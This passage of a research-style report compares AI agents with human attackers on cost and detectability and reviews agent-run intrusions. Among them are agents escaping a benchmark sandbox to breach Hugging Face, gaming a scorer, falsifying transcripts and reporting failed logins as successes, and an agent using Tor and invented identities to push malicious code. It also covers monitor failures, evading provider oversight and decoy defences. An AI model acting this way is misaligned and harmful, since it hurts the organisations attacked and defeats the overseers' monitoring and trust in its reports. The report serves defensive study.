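| Cost of ten hours | $182 | $590 | $601 |
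| Valid findings | 6 | 9 | 6.9 |
| Cost per valid finding | $30 | $66 | $87 |
| Cost per valid finding, with checks | $141 | $139 | $149 |

An hour of checking per report would almost eliminate the agents' cost advantage, because someone has to check the false reports too. However, the salary figure understates that advantage because it leaves out an employer's other costs. At the $2,000 the study actually paid, each of the professionals' valid findings cost about $290 before any checking.

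ARTEMIS's hourly rates also leave out supervision. A researcher watched the agents at all times and could stop them. At $60 an hour, supervision would raise the cost of a ten-hour run of the GPT-5 version from $182 to about $780. A criminal can skip supervision, so agents may save attackers more money than they save authorised testers.

### What the university's defenders did

The university required intrusion detection, EDR and central logging on its moderate- and high-risk systems. But the IT staff knew about the test and approved flagged actions they would normally have blocked. The study doesn't report how many actions the defences flagged or whether agents or people took them, so it didn't measure noise. Its scores show what the testers could find when staff let flagged actions proceed.

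Nobody asked the agents or the professionals to be quiet, either. The agents' instructions allowed high-volume techniques "within reason", and the professionals were told to work as they would in an ordinary penetration test. All ten professionals began with automated network scans, so human testers aren't necessarily quiet.

The agent may sometimes have been quieter than the human professionals. The second-best professional began with fast, detailed scans of the whole public and private networks, while ARTEMIS began with lighter scans and then looked more closely at machines of interest. These are only the opening moves of one person and one agent, so they don't settle which is quieter. The professionals' machines recorded their network connections, and the agents used the same kind of machine, so the data for a rough comparison of traffic may already exist. Lin and colleagues plan to connect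 their logging to SIEM systems.

### Retries cost money and leave traces

Agents were also unreliable in *Autonomous Adversary*, which tested whether five slightly newer models could move through a Windows network to a protected file. When experts supplied a nine-task plan for the simpler of two scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 completed every task in 17 to 33 minutes. Of the other two models, one completed three tasks and the other completed one. In the harder scenario, no model completed more than six of the ten tasks, even with a plan.

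Without a plan, Sonnet 4.5 worked on the simpler scenario for 199 minutes and used almost ten times as many tokens. It completed 16 of the 20 tasks it had set itself but never got the file, so an 80% completion rate doesn't mean the attack succeeded. These figures come from the best of several runs, so a typical attempt would have gone worse.

The study presents agents as a way to cut the cost of expert labour, but it reports minutes and tokens rather than dollars, and no person attempted the same tasks for comparison. The best results also depended on a plan that an expert had to write.

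Much of the expense came from retries. One agent needed nine attempts, 11 minutes and 53,000 tokens to complete a single task. Another tried 15 times to obtain an administrator's password, used about 260,000 tokens and failed. Some agents proceeded as if they had a working password, and the next machine then refused them access. Many of these failures would leave log entries on a monitored network, so unreliability can make an operation noisier as well as more expensive. The size of the effect on noise is unknown because the study left detectability to later work.

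Even a flawless run could be noisy. The experts' plan for the simpler scenario began with switching off the target's antivirus protection, which monitoring software can report. Any resulting alert would be due to the plan, whether an agent or a person carried it out.

### Task length in human time

Another way to compare agents with people is by how long a person would need for the hardest tasks an agent can reliably complete. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI timed experts on more than a third of its short hacking tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then estimated each model's time horizon, the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes with 2.5 million tokens per task.

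The figure measures difficulty, not speed. Sonnet 4.5 might finish a 16-minute task in two minutes or in an hour.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research, which tested ten professionals.

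The estimate also depends on how many tokens the agent may use. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the horizon of the best models from about two hours to 14. It also made the trend for models from the past year about 60% steeper. The Decoder reports doubling times of 40 to 50 days with the higher limit and 67 to 91 days with the lower one. Over six months, a one-hour horizon would grow to 1.7 hours if it doubled every eight months, 2.4 hours if it doubled every 4.7 months, and 13 to 24 hours if it doubled every 40 to 50 days.

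The longest horizons are the least certain. In AISI's earlier analysis, only six tasks took a person eight hours or more, and the longest took 12, so a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task in that set. Two analyses of similar data on software tasks, from the non-profit evaluator METR, suggest further caution. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that different treatments of the human times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time doesn't mean steady progress.

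An agent can become able to complete longer tasks without getting better at staying hidden. Suppose an agent takes 100 actions for each hour that a person would need, and each action has a one in 500 chance of detection. The agent then has a 33% chance of being detected during a two-hour task and a 94% chance during a 14-hour task. To keep its overall risk the same on longer tasks, it has to become quieter per action or need fewer actions.

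### How fast human-led intruders move

Criminals were already fast before agents became common. "Breakout time" is the time from an intruder's first access until they start moving to other machines (SecurityBrief, *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike*, 2026). CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, reports that the average breakout time of criminal intrusions in 2025 was 29 minutes and the fastest was 27 seconds. By comparison, the analysts in Prophet Security's survey took an average of 55 minutes just to pick up an alert.

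A later CrowdStrike report (2026) describes a criminal group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes. A person who typed each command and thought about the result could not break out in 27 seconds, so human-led intrusions must already rely on prepared scripts. The realistic comparison for an agent is therefore a person with automated tools.

These figures aren't a pure measure of human speed, because CrowdStrike also reports that attackers are using AI more. But they are a reasonable baseline, since Kutscher writes that Mandiant doesn't consider 2025 the year when breaches were "the direct result of AI". They aren't directly comparable with the times from cyber ranges. The fastest run on Zero Energy took more than five hours, but that time covers solving the whole range, whereas breakout time stops when the intruder starts to spread.

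An intruder who moves fast at the start can still stay for a long time. In Mandiant's 2025 figures, the median dwell time was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who get inside by being hired, compared with 14 days overall. Mandiant says these two kinds of case largely explain why the overall median rose that year.

An intruder who stays for 122 days may be active on only a few of them. Most tests instead run an agent continuously until it succeeds or reaches its limit, so they measure its speed but not its ability to wait. Waiting needn't cost much for an agent, because a paused program uses no tokens, while a human team may still have to be paid. Evaluators could test an agent's ability to wait by giving it weeks instead of hours and letting it decide when to act.

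### Four prices for the same operation

How an agent compares with a human team on cost can depend heavily on whether cost is measured per hour, per attempt, per success or per undetected success. In an invented example, an agent's run takes two hours and costs $50, while a human team's attempt takes 40 hours and costs $3,000. The agent succeeds in 60% of its runs and succeeds undetected in 20%. The team succeeds in 80% of its attempts and succeeds undetected in 60%.

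| | Agent | Human team | How many times cheaper the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $25 | $75 | 3 |
| Cost per attempt | $50 | $3,000 | 60 |
| Cost per success | $83 | $3,750 | 45 |
| Cost per undetected success | $250 | $5,000 | 20 |

The last two rows show the cost of an attempt divided by the share of attempts with the desired result. For undetected successes, this gives $50 / 0.20 = \$250$ for the agent and $3{,}000 / 0.60 = \$5{,}000$ for the team.

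The agent looks least impressive on hourly rate, which leaves out how quickly it finishes, and most impressive on cost per attempt, which leaves out failures. Two thirds of the agent's successes are detected, compared with a quarter of the team's, so counting only undetected successes removes more than half of the agent's cost advantage per success. The agent is still cheaper per undetected success as long as more than 1% of its runs succeed undetected.

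That advantage holds only if the attacker can keep trying, as a criminal with many possible victims can. For the price of one human operation, the agent can be run 60 times, with 12 undetected successes expected. For a spy who gets a single attempt, suppose that only an undetected success counts and that it is worth $V$ dollars. The agent's expected value is then $0.2V - 50$ and the team's is $0.6V - 3{,}000$, so the team is better when $V$ is above 7,375 dollars. If exposure also causes a loss and the agent is detected more often than the team, that threshold is lower.

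Supervision also narrows the cost gap. If an authorised tester pays someone $60 an hour to watch the agent, each run costs $170 and each undetected success costs $850. The agent is then about six times cheaper than the team, rather than 20 times. In other settings, an agent may reduce labour costs by making a specialist unnecessary. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that people with no security expertise can now use an agent to solve, in less than an hour, challenges that had been very difficult even for technical users who had chatbots and eight hours.

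Published figures cover, at most, an agent's cost per token, per attempt and per success, but not per undetected success. AISI found that Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task and the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28, on tasks that both solved every time, so cost per attempt and cost per success were the same. DeepSeek V4-Pro is also much cheaper per run on The Last Ones, but it doesn't get as far, so its cost per attempt is a poor guide to the cost of finishing. Irregular reports that successful runs by GPT-6 Astra cost substantially less than those by GPT-5.6 Sol at the same price per token. GPT-6.2 Astra never failed on Zero Energy, so its cost per success there equals its cost per run, but the published results don't include enough information to calculate its cost per undetected success.

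### What a fair comparison of noise would need

For a fair comparison, people and agents would have to attack the same target with the same starting access and the same monitoring. Both would need the same instruction to stay quiet, since a professional told only to find as many flaws as possible has no more reason to be discreet than an agent does. The defenders shouldn't know which kind of attacker they face, and they should respond as they normally would. The organisers would have to reset the network and clear old alerts between attempts, or the first attacker's noise could count against the second.

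A comparison of noise would depend on whether alerts are counted per action or per operation. Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions and raises 20 alerts, while a person takes 200 actions and raises five. The agent raises one alert per 100 actions and the person one per 40, but the agent raises four times as many alerts overall. A defender would care more about the total for the operation and how early the first serious alert came.

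No published study appears to have met all these conditions. Lin and colleagues tested people and agents on the same monitored network, but they didn't ask for stealth, and the defenders let flagged actions through. The agents in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* and *Synthetic APTs* were monitored and asked to be stealthy, but neither study included human attackers. CISA's red team attacked two monitored organisations with the same plan, but the attackers were all people.

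CrowdStrike reports that activity by AI agents now produces 2.5 times as many leads for its threat hunters as manual activity does. This shows that defenders have more agent activity to sort through, but not that an attacking agent is 2.5 times as noisy as a human intruder. CrowdStrike attributes the growing volume of signals to the widespread adoption of AI, which includes ordinary agents doing their owners' work, and the figure isn't adjusted for how much each group did.

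The cost of human teams may be the main obstacle to a proper study. If the true rates of undetected success were 20% and 60%, as in the example, researchers would need about 23 attempts by the agent and 23 by human teams for an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The agent's attempts would cost $1,150 and the human teams' $69,000.

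## How were real agent-run intrusions noticed?

No experiment has yet fairly compared how much noise agents and human hackers make, but several real intrusions show what gave agents away. The victim, the company that provides the AI model, whoever is running the agent, and outsiders such as security researchers can all notice an intrusion, but each sees a different part of the operation.

### An espionage campaign noticed by the model's provider

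In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group was using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into organisations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

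Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People picked the targets and approved the main steps, such as using stolen passwords to move further into a network. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving its work. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests at several operations a second, a pace no person could keep up by hand.

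The operators had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms, and they split the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic writes that the "sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. As in risk-based alerting, the accumulated activity was more suspicious than any single request. By then, Claude had already extracted data from some victims, and the group had apparently handed its access to other teams for longer operations. Anthropic spent the next ten days tracing the campaign, banning accounts and notifying affected organisations.

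Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so the time to detection is unknown. It also doesn't say whether any victim had noticed. The activity may have looked far less alarming to each victim than it did to Anthropic. If the agents spread five operations a second evenly over 30 targets, each target would receive ten a minute. Some of the work, such as sorting stolen data, could have been done without touching the victims' networks.

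### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI did

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, with its usual cyber safeguards switched off. The agents used unknown software flaws and exposed login details to leave their isolated test environment and enter the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seems to have been to learn how the benchmark scored them.

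Hugging Face noticed its compromise when the language model it uses to sort security data linked several signals, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company published the disclosure on Thursday 16 July and dated the detection to "earlier this week", so it probably recognised the attack on about 13 July. It didn't yet know who was behind the agents or which model they ran on.

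By then, according to OpenAI's technical report, the agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, taken full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from a single worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A defender who takes four hours to respond would have had to notice within the first nine to prevent that. Much of the attack took place over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

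noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* summarises the company's later, more detailed account. It records about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July, including the agents' escape from OpenAI's test environment. Several layers of Hugging Face's security software, including its SIEM, produced signals during the attack. But the alerts kept too low a severity, and nobody assembled them into a single picture while the attack was running. That is compatible with the first account if the system linked the signals late.

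The busiest day was Saturday 11 July, with 7,677 actions, or about five a minute. If each action had an independent one in 500 chance of being detected, the agents would go unnoticed all day about once in five million attempts. Even if only half the actions touched Hugging Face's network, the chance would be about one in 2,000. Yet the company apparently didn't recognise the attack that day. The simple formula fails here because many low-severity alerts may not reveal an attack until someone connects them.

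Noise can make an attack harder to understand. According to noze, Hugging Face couldn't practically reconstruct so many actions by hand, and used AI agents to separate the real damage from decoy activity. Detecting the intrusion also didn't end it immediately. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent spent about two and a half days inside the company and rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one path.

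### The warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice that its agents were out of bounds.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of incident response still didn't know about the board in early July |
| 27 June | An alert about scanning inside the research network | On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and let the test continue |
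| 5 July | An alert after a shared software server went down | Staff found that agents had gained administrator control, took the server offline and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert about unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert on 27 June worked as intended, and the staff correctly identified the cause. They didn't treat it as an attack, probably because the test was supposed to involve hacking. Any defender who knows about an authorised test faces this problem, because the expected activity looks just like unexpected activity. On 5 July, the staff recognised a compromise, but after they closed the flaws they knew about, the agents soon found another.

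OpenAI did not detect the Hugging Face intrusion while it was happening. Activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered an alert on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended. While investigating, OpenAI found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and asked the company to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so. Willison (2026) points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that this was how OpenAI learned it was responsible. OpenAI made the connection about nine days after its agents first got into Hugging Face's systems and 55 days after the team's observation in May.

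OpenAI has since run its automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before they happen, on records of the incident. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This result is preliminary and comes from the company whose monitoring failed, but it suggests the main problem was where OpenAI had switched monitoring on.

The incident is weak evidence of how well such agents can hide from people. OpenAI found many attempts to fool the automatic scorer but little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers. A section heading in the report by Wijk and colleagues, quoted in the LessWrong comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, also describes agents as only rarely motivated to evade human detection. An agent motivated to hide from people might have produced fewer of the signals that Hugging Face eventually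 linked.

### A Tor connection at the AI Security Institute

On the morning of 28 July 2026, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff then found that an agent that was supposed to be attacking a simulated network had tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It had invented several identities to persuade the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

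That hour is the response time. The unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed. In that time, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use.

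The agent exposed itself by using Tor to get around a restriction on the code-sharing site GitHub. Tor can hide a user's origin from the website they visit, but its use can stand out on the network where the traffic starts. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring, because the evaluation itself was not monitored as it ran. Without the Tor connection, the behaviour might have continued for longer.

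People outside AISI also spotted some of the activity. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure environment. When someone publicly challenged the agent's proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. AISI has found no real-world harm, but it concludes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

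### Criminal cases found from the attacker's side

In several criminal cases, much of the evidence came from the attackers' own servers. Artex is an open-source program that connects language models to hacking tools, originally for authorised tests. The security company Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted it, 1,608 of them live and publicly accessible (*Inside ARTEX*, 2026). Ten of them exposed their full databases by mistake, which let the researchers read the operators' instructions and follow the agents' steps.

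Gibson (2026), in *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks*, describes one cryptocurrency campaign from these databases. Its operator set 292 objectives and sent no further prompts. The agents exchanged 400,791 messages and reported 230 findings, but the campaign earned nothing. The agents sometimes took a successful server reply as proof that they had stolen cryptocurrency. ARTEMIS made a similar mistake when it reported a failed login as a success, and Anthropic found that Claude had claimed to have working passwords when it didn't.

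Attacks on South Korean banks drew attention to Artex. Its developer then closed the source code, but copies remained available. The FBI issued a warning about Artex in November (Eswar, 2026, *FBI Warns Hackers Are Weaponizing ARTEX AI Framework to Launch Autonomous Cyberattacks*). Researchers have also found security flaws in Artex itself, which may expose more of its users (Jungco, 2026, *ARTEX AI Hacking Tool Can Be Hacked*).

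A case in Mexico went undiscovered for much longer. According to *AI Attacks Are No Longer Experimental* (2026), a single operator used commercial AI to compromise nine government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, reaching tax records, civil registry data, patient files and electoral infrastructure. Researchers learned what had happened only after recovering material from the attacker's servers. This account is second-hand, and an agency may have noticed something without making it public. But Lagonsin (2026), in *AI now drives live cyber attacks, Check Point says*, also reports a criminal breach of several Mexican agencies in which the attacker used AI inside the live intrusion.

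An exposed operator server also led researchers to Bissa Scanner, a platform for attacking many victims at once (Check Point Research, *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026*, 2026). Clark's *AI agent at the wheel* describes an intrusion that researchers at the security company Sysdig observed directly, in which an attacker's agent got in through a known flaw and copied an internal database within an hour. At the average pace in Prophet Security's survey, analysts would still have been working on the first alert when the agent finished.

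### How much noise operators accept

The Artex operators seem to have cared little about noise. They mostly set a goal, left the agents to work and occasionally checked on progress. An operator who isn't watching can't tell an agent to slow down when a target starts to react. Some of their goals were inherently noisy, such as knocking gambling websites offline. Most also chose targets opportunistically, so they lost little when an attempt failed. According to ABC News' *What is ARTEX* (2026), the tool lets people with minimal computer skills carry out attacks, so some operators may not know how visible their agents are. Messages between agents are a poor measure of noise, though, because many never reach a victim.

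GTG-1002 is harder to explain, because spies usually have more to lose from exposure. The campaign had about 30 targets, so losing one mattered less than it would to a spy who needs one particular document. The group relied overwhelmingly on freely available tools, so it didn't lose a rare capability when it was exposed. It also seems to have passed its access to other teams, which could have worked quietly after a noisy break-in. Or it may have expected Anthropic to be less attentive than it was.

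Check Point Research describes a criminal case which suggests that some agents do cover their tracks. After gaining full control of a civil registry server, the model altered file timestamps without a specific request. This was consistent with the standing penetration-testing instructions the operator had given it, so the behaviour may have come from those instructions.

Nobody at OpenAI or AISI had decided how much noise was acceptable. AISI hadn't told its agents to avoid real people or the open internet, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

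### Four views of the same attack

| Observer | What they can see | What they usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Activity on their own network | The agent's instructions and its other targets |
| Model provider | Instructions, replies and tool results across all of a customer's targets | The victim's logs, and work done with another company's model |
| Whoever runs the agent | Complete transcripts and outgoing traffic | Whether the victim has noticed |
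| Outsiders | Exposed servers, public posts and traffic through their own services | Most private operations |

A provider can connect attacks on victims who don't know about each other, and can warn victims who received no alert. It can also stop an attack by banning the attacker's account, without access to any victim's network. Anthropic has continued to publish such cases. The malware catalogue Malpedia links 37 group names to Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report, though some may not involve agent-run intrusions.

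The provider can't easily check whether a network's owner has agreed to a test, and GTG-1002 exploited this by posing as a group of security professionals. Stricter filters would block more impostors, but also more real defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safeguards blocked its requests for containing real attack commands, so it had to switch to GLM-5.2, an open model, on its own machines. The company says AI helped it do in hours what would usually take days.

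The agent's own records are the most detailed evidence, but they can take a lot of work to analyze. Wijk and colleagues had more than 70,000 messages and about 1,300 very long transcripts. They used roughly $400,000 of AI credits and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The records may also be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts the team evaluated, an agent had in some places made the transcript show a different command from the one it ran. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless those monitors use a separate record.

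Defenders rarely see a criminal's records. Check Point could read the databases of ten of 2,557 Artex systems, about 0.4%. Outsiders can therefore reveal a lot about a few operations, but often too late to help the victims.

### Why open models remove the provider's view

Anyone can download an open model and run it on private machines. No outside company then receives the instructions, so no company can notice a suspicious pattern, ban the account or warn the victims. The user can also remove any monitoring that came with the software. That leaves only the other three observers, including the attacker.

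Artex shows how easily an attacker can leave a provider that watches for misuse. Across the ten exposed systems, the researchers saw safeguards intervene only with Claude Opus 5.5. The operator then switched to more permissive Chinese models. DeepSeek Flash models were the most common overall, and American models appeared on only three systems.

Instead of running an open model privately, many people use one through a hosting company, which can in principle monitor requests as Anthropic does. The published findings don't separate private use from hosted use, so it is unclear how many of these operators avoided monitoring by running a model privately and how many chose a provider that didn't object.

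An attacker who wants this privacy may have to accept weaker performance. DeepSeek V4-Pro, for example, got less far on The Last Ones than the leading closed models. But it is also far cheaper, so a criminal might accept a less capable agent to avoid being watched by a provider. Better detection by providers would then protect people mainly from attackers who need the best models or haven't thought about who can see their requests.

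### The intrusions nobody noticed

These cases are a biased sample because they include only intrusions that somebody noticed. Suppose agents carry out 100 noisy operations and 100 quiet ones, and somebody notices 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. The known cases would be 90 noisy operations and 10 quiet ones. Anyone who generalized from them would conclude that nine in ten operations are noisy, although the true share is half.

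Known cases can't correct this by themselves. If 10% of them are quiet, the share of quiet operations overall depends on how much easier the noisy ones are to notice:

| How many times likelier people are to notice a noisy operation | True share of quiet operations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 90 | 91% |

To choose between these rows, researchers would need to know how many quiet operations everyone missed, which is exactly the missing information.

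Even a detected intrusion enters the public record as agent-run only if someone recognises that an agent was involved and the organisation publishes what it found. Hugging Face saw many thousands of automated actions, but defenders might mistake a slow, careful agent for a person. OpenAI, Anthropic, AISI and Hugging Face all chose to publish, but many victims prefer to keep quiet. The publicly known cases are therefore probably noisier and more dramatic than agent-run intrusions as a whole.

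The cases that came from attackers' servers have a different bias, toward careless operators, who may also run noisier attacks. Check Point found the exposed databases because the operators had misconfigured them, whether or not any victim had noticed an attack. Such cases can therefore include intrusions that victims never noticed, as may have happened in Mexico, which makes them a better place to look for missed intrusions than victims' reports. Researchers could ask the victims named in the databases whether they had seen an alert before being contacted.

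AISI's incident comes closest to giving a real rate, because staff reviewed all 122 runs after the alert, including those that had caused no alarm. AISI and OpenAI have since searched the records of earlier runs for similar behaviour. Such audits can find cases that monitoring missed, but only among agents whose records the auditors hold, and nobody has a complete set of records for the agents that criminals and spies run.

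## What traces give AI agents away, and can decoys exploit them?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face took thousands of actions on their busiest day, far more than people could type. Smaller attacks are harder to classify. A defender with a few dozen log entries may be facing a person, a scripted scanner that sends a fixed list of requests, or an AI agent that adapts to each reply. A defender who knows which it is can judge how quickly to respond and whether a model provider might be able to help. The defender still won't know who is responsible, since the imitated groups in *Synthetic APTs* all opened their attacks in much the same way.

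### Pace, persistence and breadth

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) used response times to look for AI agents among real attackers. Their fake servers on the internet recorded 8,130,731 attack attempts in about three months. In their earlier tests, agents typically replied within 1.7 seconds, while people took several seconds to read and type. A very fast reply is therefore unlikely to come from a person typing by hand, but it could come from a script, because most of the scripted bots were just as fast. Slow replies are ambiguous too. One visitor obeyed instructions written for AI agents but often waited more than ten seconds between commands. Reworr and Volkov suspected a person but couldn't rule out a slow agent. The study can't give an error rate because nobody knew who the attackers really were.

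Ordinary software can also look like an agent. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) considers two programs that behave identically, only one of which is an agent. A detector that looks only at behaviour cannot tell them apart, so it either misses the agent or flags the other program too. Real programs rarely behave identically, but tools that build software automatically differ from agents only "in timing and volume, not in kind". A detector strict enough to ignore these tools will therefore miss some agents.

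Defenders can see an attacker persist after failure, but it is harder to tell whether that attacker is an AI agent. *ATOBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) made successful attacks look like failures, and the agents responded with a median of 14 extra actions and nine extra repeats. They also switched more often between parts of the website and types of attack. This mix of repetition and improvisation may distinguish agents from scanners that follow a fixed list, but a determined person would improvise too. The experiment included no people or scanners, so it could not measure a false-alarm rate.

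Agents also tend to search widely, which makes them likely to run into decoys. Tracebit's *AI Agents vs. Canaries* covers 951 attacks by ten models on a cloud network. In 95.9% of the runs that compromised the network, a decoy raised an alarm before the attack succeeded, according to Tracebit, which sells decoys. All the runs were attacks, so the study doesn't show how often a curious employee would set off the same alarms.

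### Text that only a language model would answer

Reworr and Volkov also planted instructions addressed to a language model. They assumed that a scripted bot wouldn't understand them and that a person couldn't respond as quickly as a model. Eight sessions out of more than eight million looked like possible AI agents. The method may have missed others, because an agent that ignored the instructions would have passed for a bot or a person.

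Newer models recognise such text as a trick. Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026), in *Say Shibboleth*, planted a request for the agent's model name and tested five models on it. No agent gave its true name in 30 runs. The agents did send 27 replies, most of them empty or with a made-up name, so the request could still show that a language model was reading it. But the agents recognised the request as an attempt to manipulate them, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers analysed, they then called the machine a trap.

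*Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck et al., 2026) found a similar trade-off with fake web services that used a language model to write their replies. Agents recognised 24% of the ordinary fakes and sent them an average of 78.5 requests. When the fakes also tried to plant instructions, agents recognised 50% of them and sent an average of 49.1 requests, which gave the defender less to learn from.

Planted text can still stop some agents. Tracebit reports that a short string in a decoy triggered the safety guardrails of Claude Opus 4.8 and cut the rate at which it achieved full compromise from 93% to zero. This defence would probably do little against a model without such guardrails.

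Pasquini and colleagues had more success when they made the request part of the service. Their fake services required visitors to name their model during an ordinary-looking sign-in and then to write short notes justifying what they wanted. In tests with 15 models, the declared name and the writing style together identified the model in 90% to 92% of runs. Style alone identified it in about half. In a smaller test, the researchers told six models to give a false name. The models complied in 92% of runs, but their style still identified them in 77%. A separate trap identified the agent's controlling software in 92% of runs from how it handled slow replies, passwords and simultaneous requests.

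These figures measure how well a defender can tell one agent from another. The tests included no human or scripted visitors, so they don't show how often the method would mistake such a visitor for an agent. A person who asked a chatbot to write the notes would presumably leave traces of the chatbot's style in them.

### Why decoys work, and where they fail

A honeytoken (or canary) is a single fake credential, file or record that works like a honeypot. Ordinary work should never touch either kind of decoy, so an alert from one is much more informative than most alerts.

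Decoys also put intruders at more risk the more they explore. Suppose an intruder finds 100 passwords, five of them fake. A person who tries three at random has a 14% chance of using a fake one, while an agent that tries 20 at random has a 68% chance.

But real agents don't choose at random. In *Optional Traps*, Ghifiardi (2026) gave a small model a website with several decoys and one genuine leaked key. In both runs with decoys, the agent found the key and exported the protected records in six requests without touching a decoy. It had no reason to look further. Ghifiardi then compared three versions of the site, using another small model and telling it where to look.

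| Version of the site | Agent exported the records | Defence caught and blocked the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Real key leaked | 20 of 20 runs | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Leak closed, fake key in its place | 0 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Closing the leak was enough to protect the records. The fake key only helped detect the intruder, but that matters if the intruder would otherwise move on to another weakness.

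Because a decoy alert is so informative, a defender can automate the response to it. In another of Ghifiardi's tests, an attacker with a valid key logged in to a decoy and lost access about 0.3 seconds later, while a legitimate user completed all 100 requests. A response that fast could stop even an agent that finishes its attack in two hours.

False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic, and AI agents are changing how often they occur. One legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used a fake one it found instead, so the system blocked it. Another saw the bait and left it alone. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but the problem will probably grow as companies run more agents of their own. Ghifiardi recommends responses that are easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block.

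### False evidence that an attack has failed

Defenders can also mislead an agent about what it has achieved. For ATOBench, released in August 2026, Chen and colleagues ran five models on a practice web shop with three real flaws. They did 225 pairs of runs under the same conditions, except that one agent in each pair received some false replies. The shop still carried out every request.

- **SQL injection**, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. Successful attacks of the usual kinds looked like a rejected login or an empty search, every time.
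- **Access to another customer's basket.** The first two times, the basket appeared to be the agent's own and empty. The third reply was genuine.
- **A login token containing scrambled password data.** The first token came without the data, but later ones contained it.

The table shows the number of runs, out of 15, in which the agent found real proof of the flaw and reported it correctly. In each cell, the first number is for runs with genuine replies and the second is for runs with false ones.

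| Model | SQL injection | Basket | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9 → 0 | 8 → 8 | 15 → 13 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 4 → 0 | 9 → 8 | 13 → 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7 → 0 | 2 → 4 | 9 → 10 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 4 → 0 | 10 → 6 | 15 → 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 → 0 | 5 → 4 | 11 → 3 |

Overall, false replies cut the number of correct findings from 130 to 74 out of 225. With false replies, DeepSeek made the most correct findings (21) and GPT-5.5 the fewest (seven). With 15 runs per cell, differences of one or two could easily be due to chance.

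No model recovered from the false replies about SQL injection. Agents took more actions in 64 of the 75 pairs, but they tried a substantially different approach in only 19 runs, and none of those runs found proof. Doubling the time limit in 18 further pairs didn't help. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference between the flaws to the kind of evidence involved. But the false replies also lasted longer for SQL injection, whereas an agent could learn the truth about the basket or the token just by trying again. Repeating the test with the same number of false replies for each flaw would separate the two explanations.

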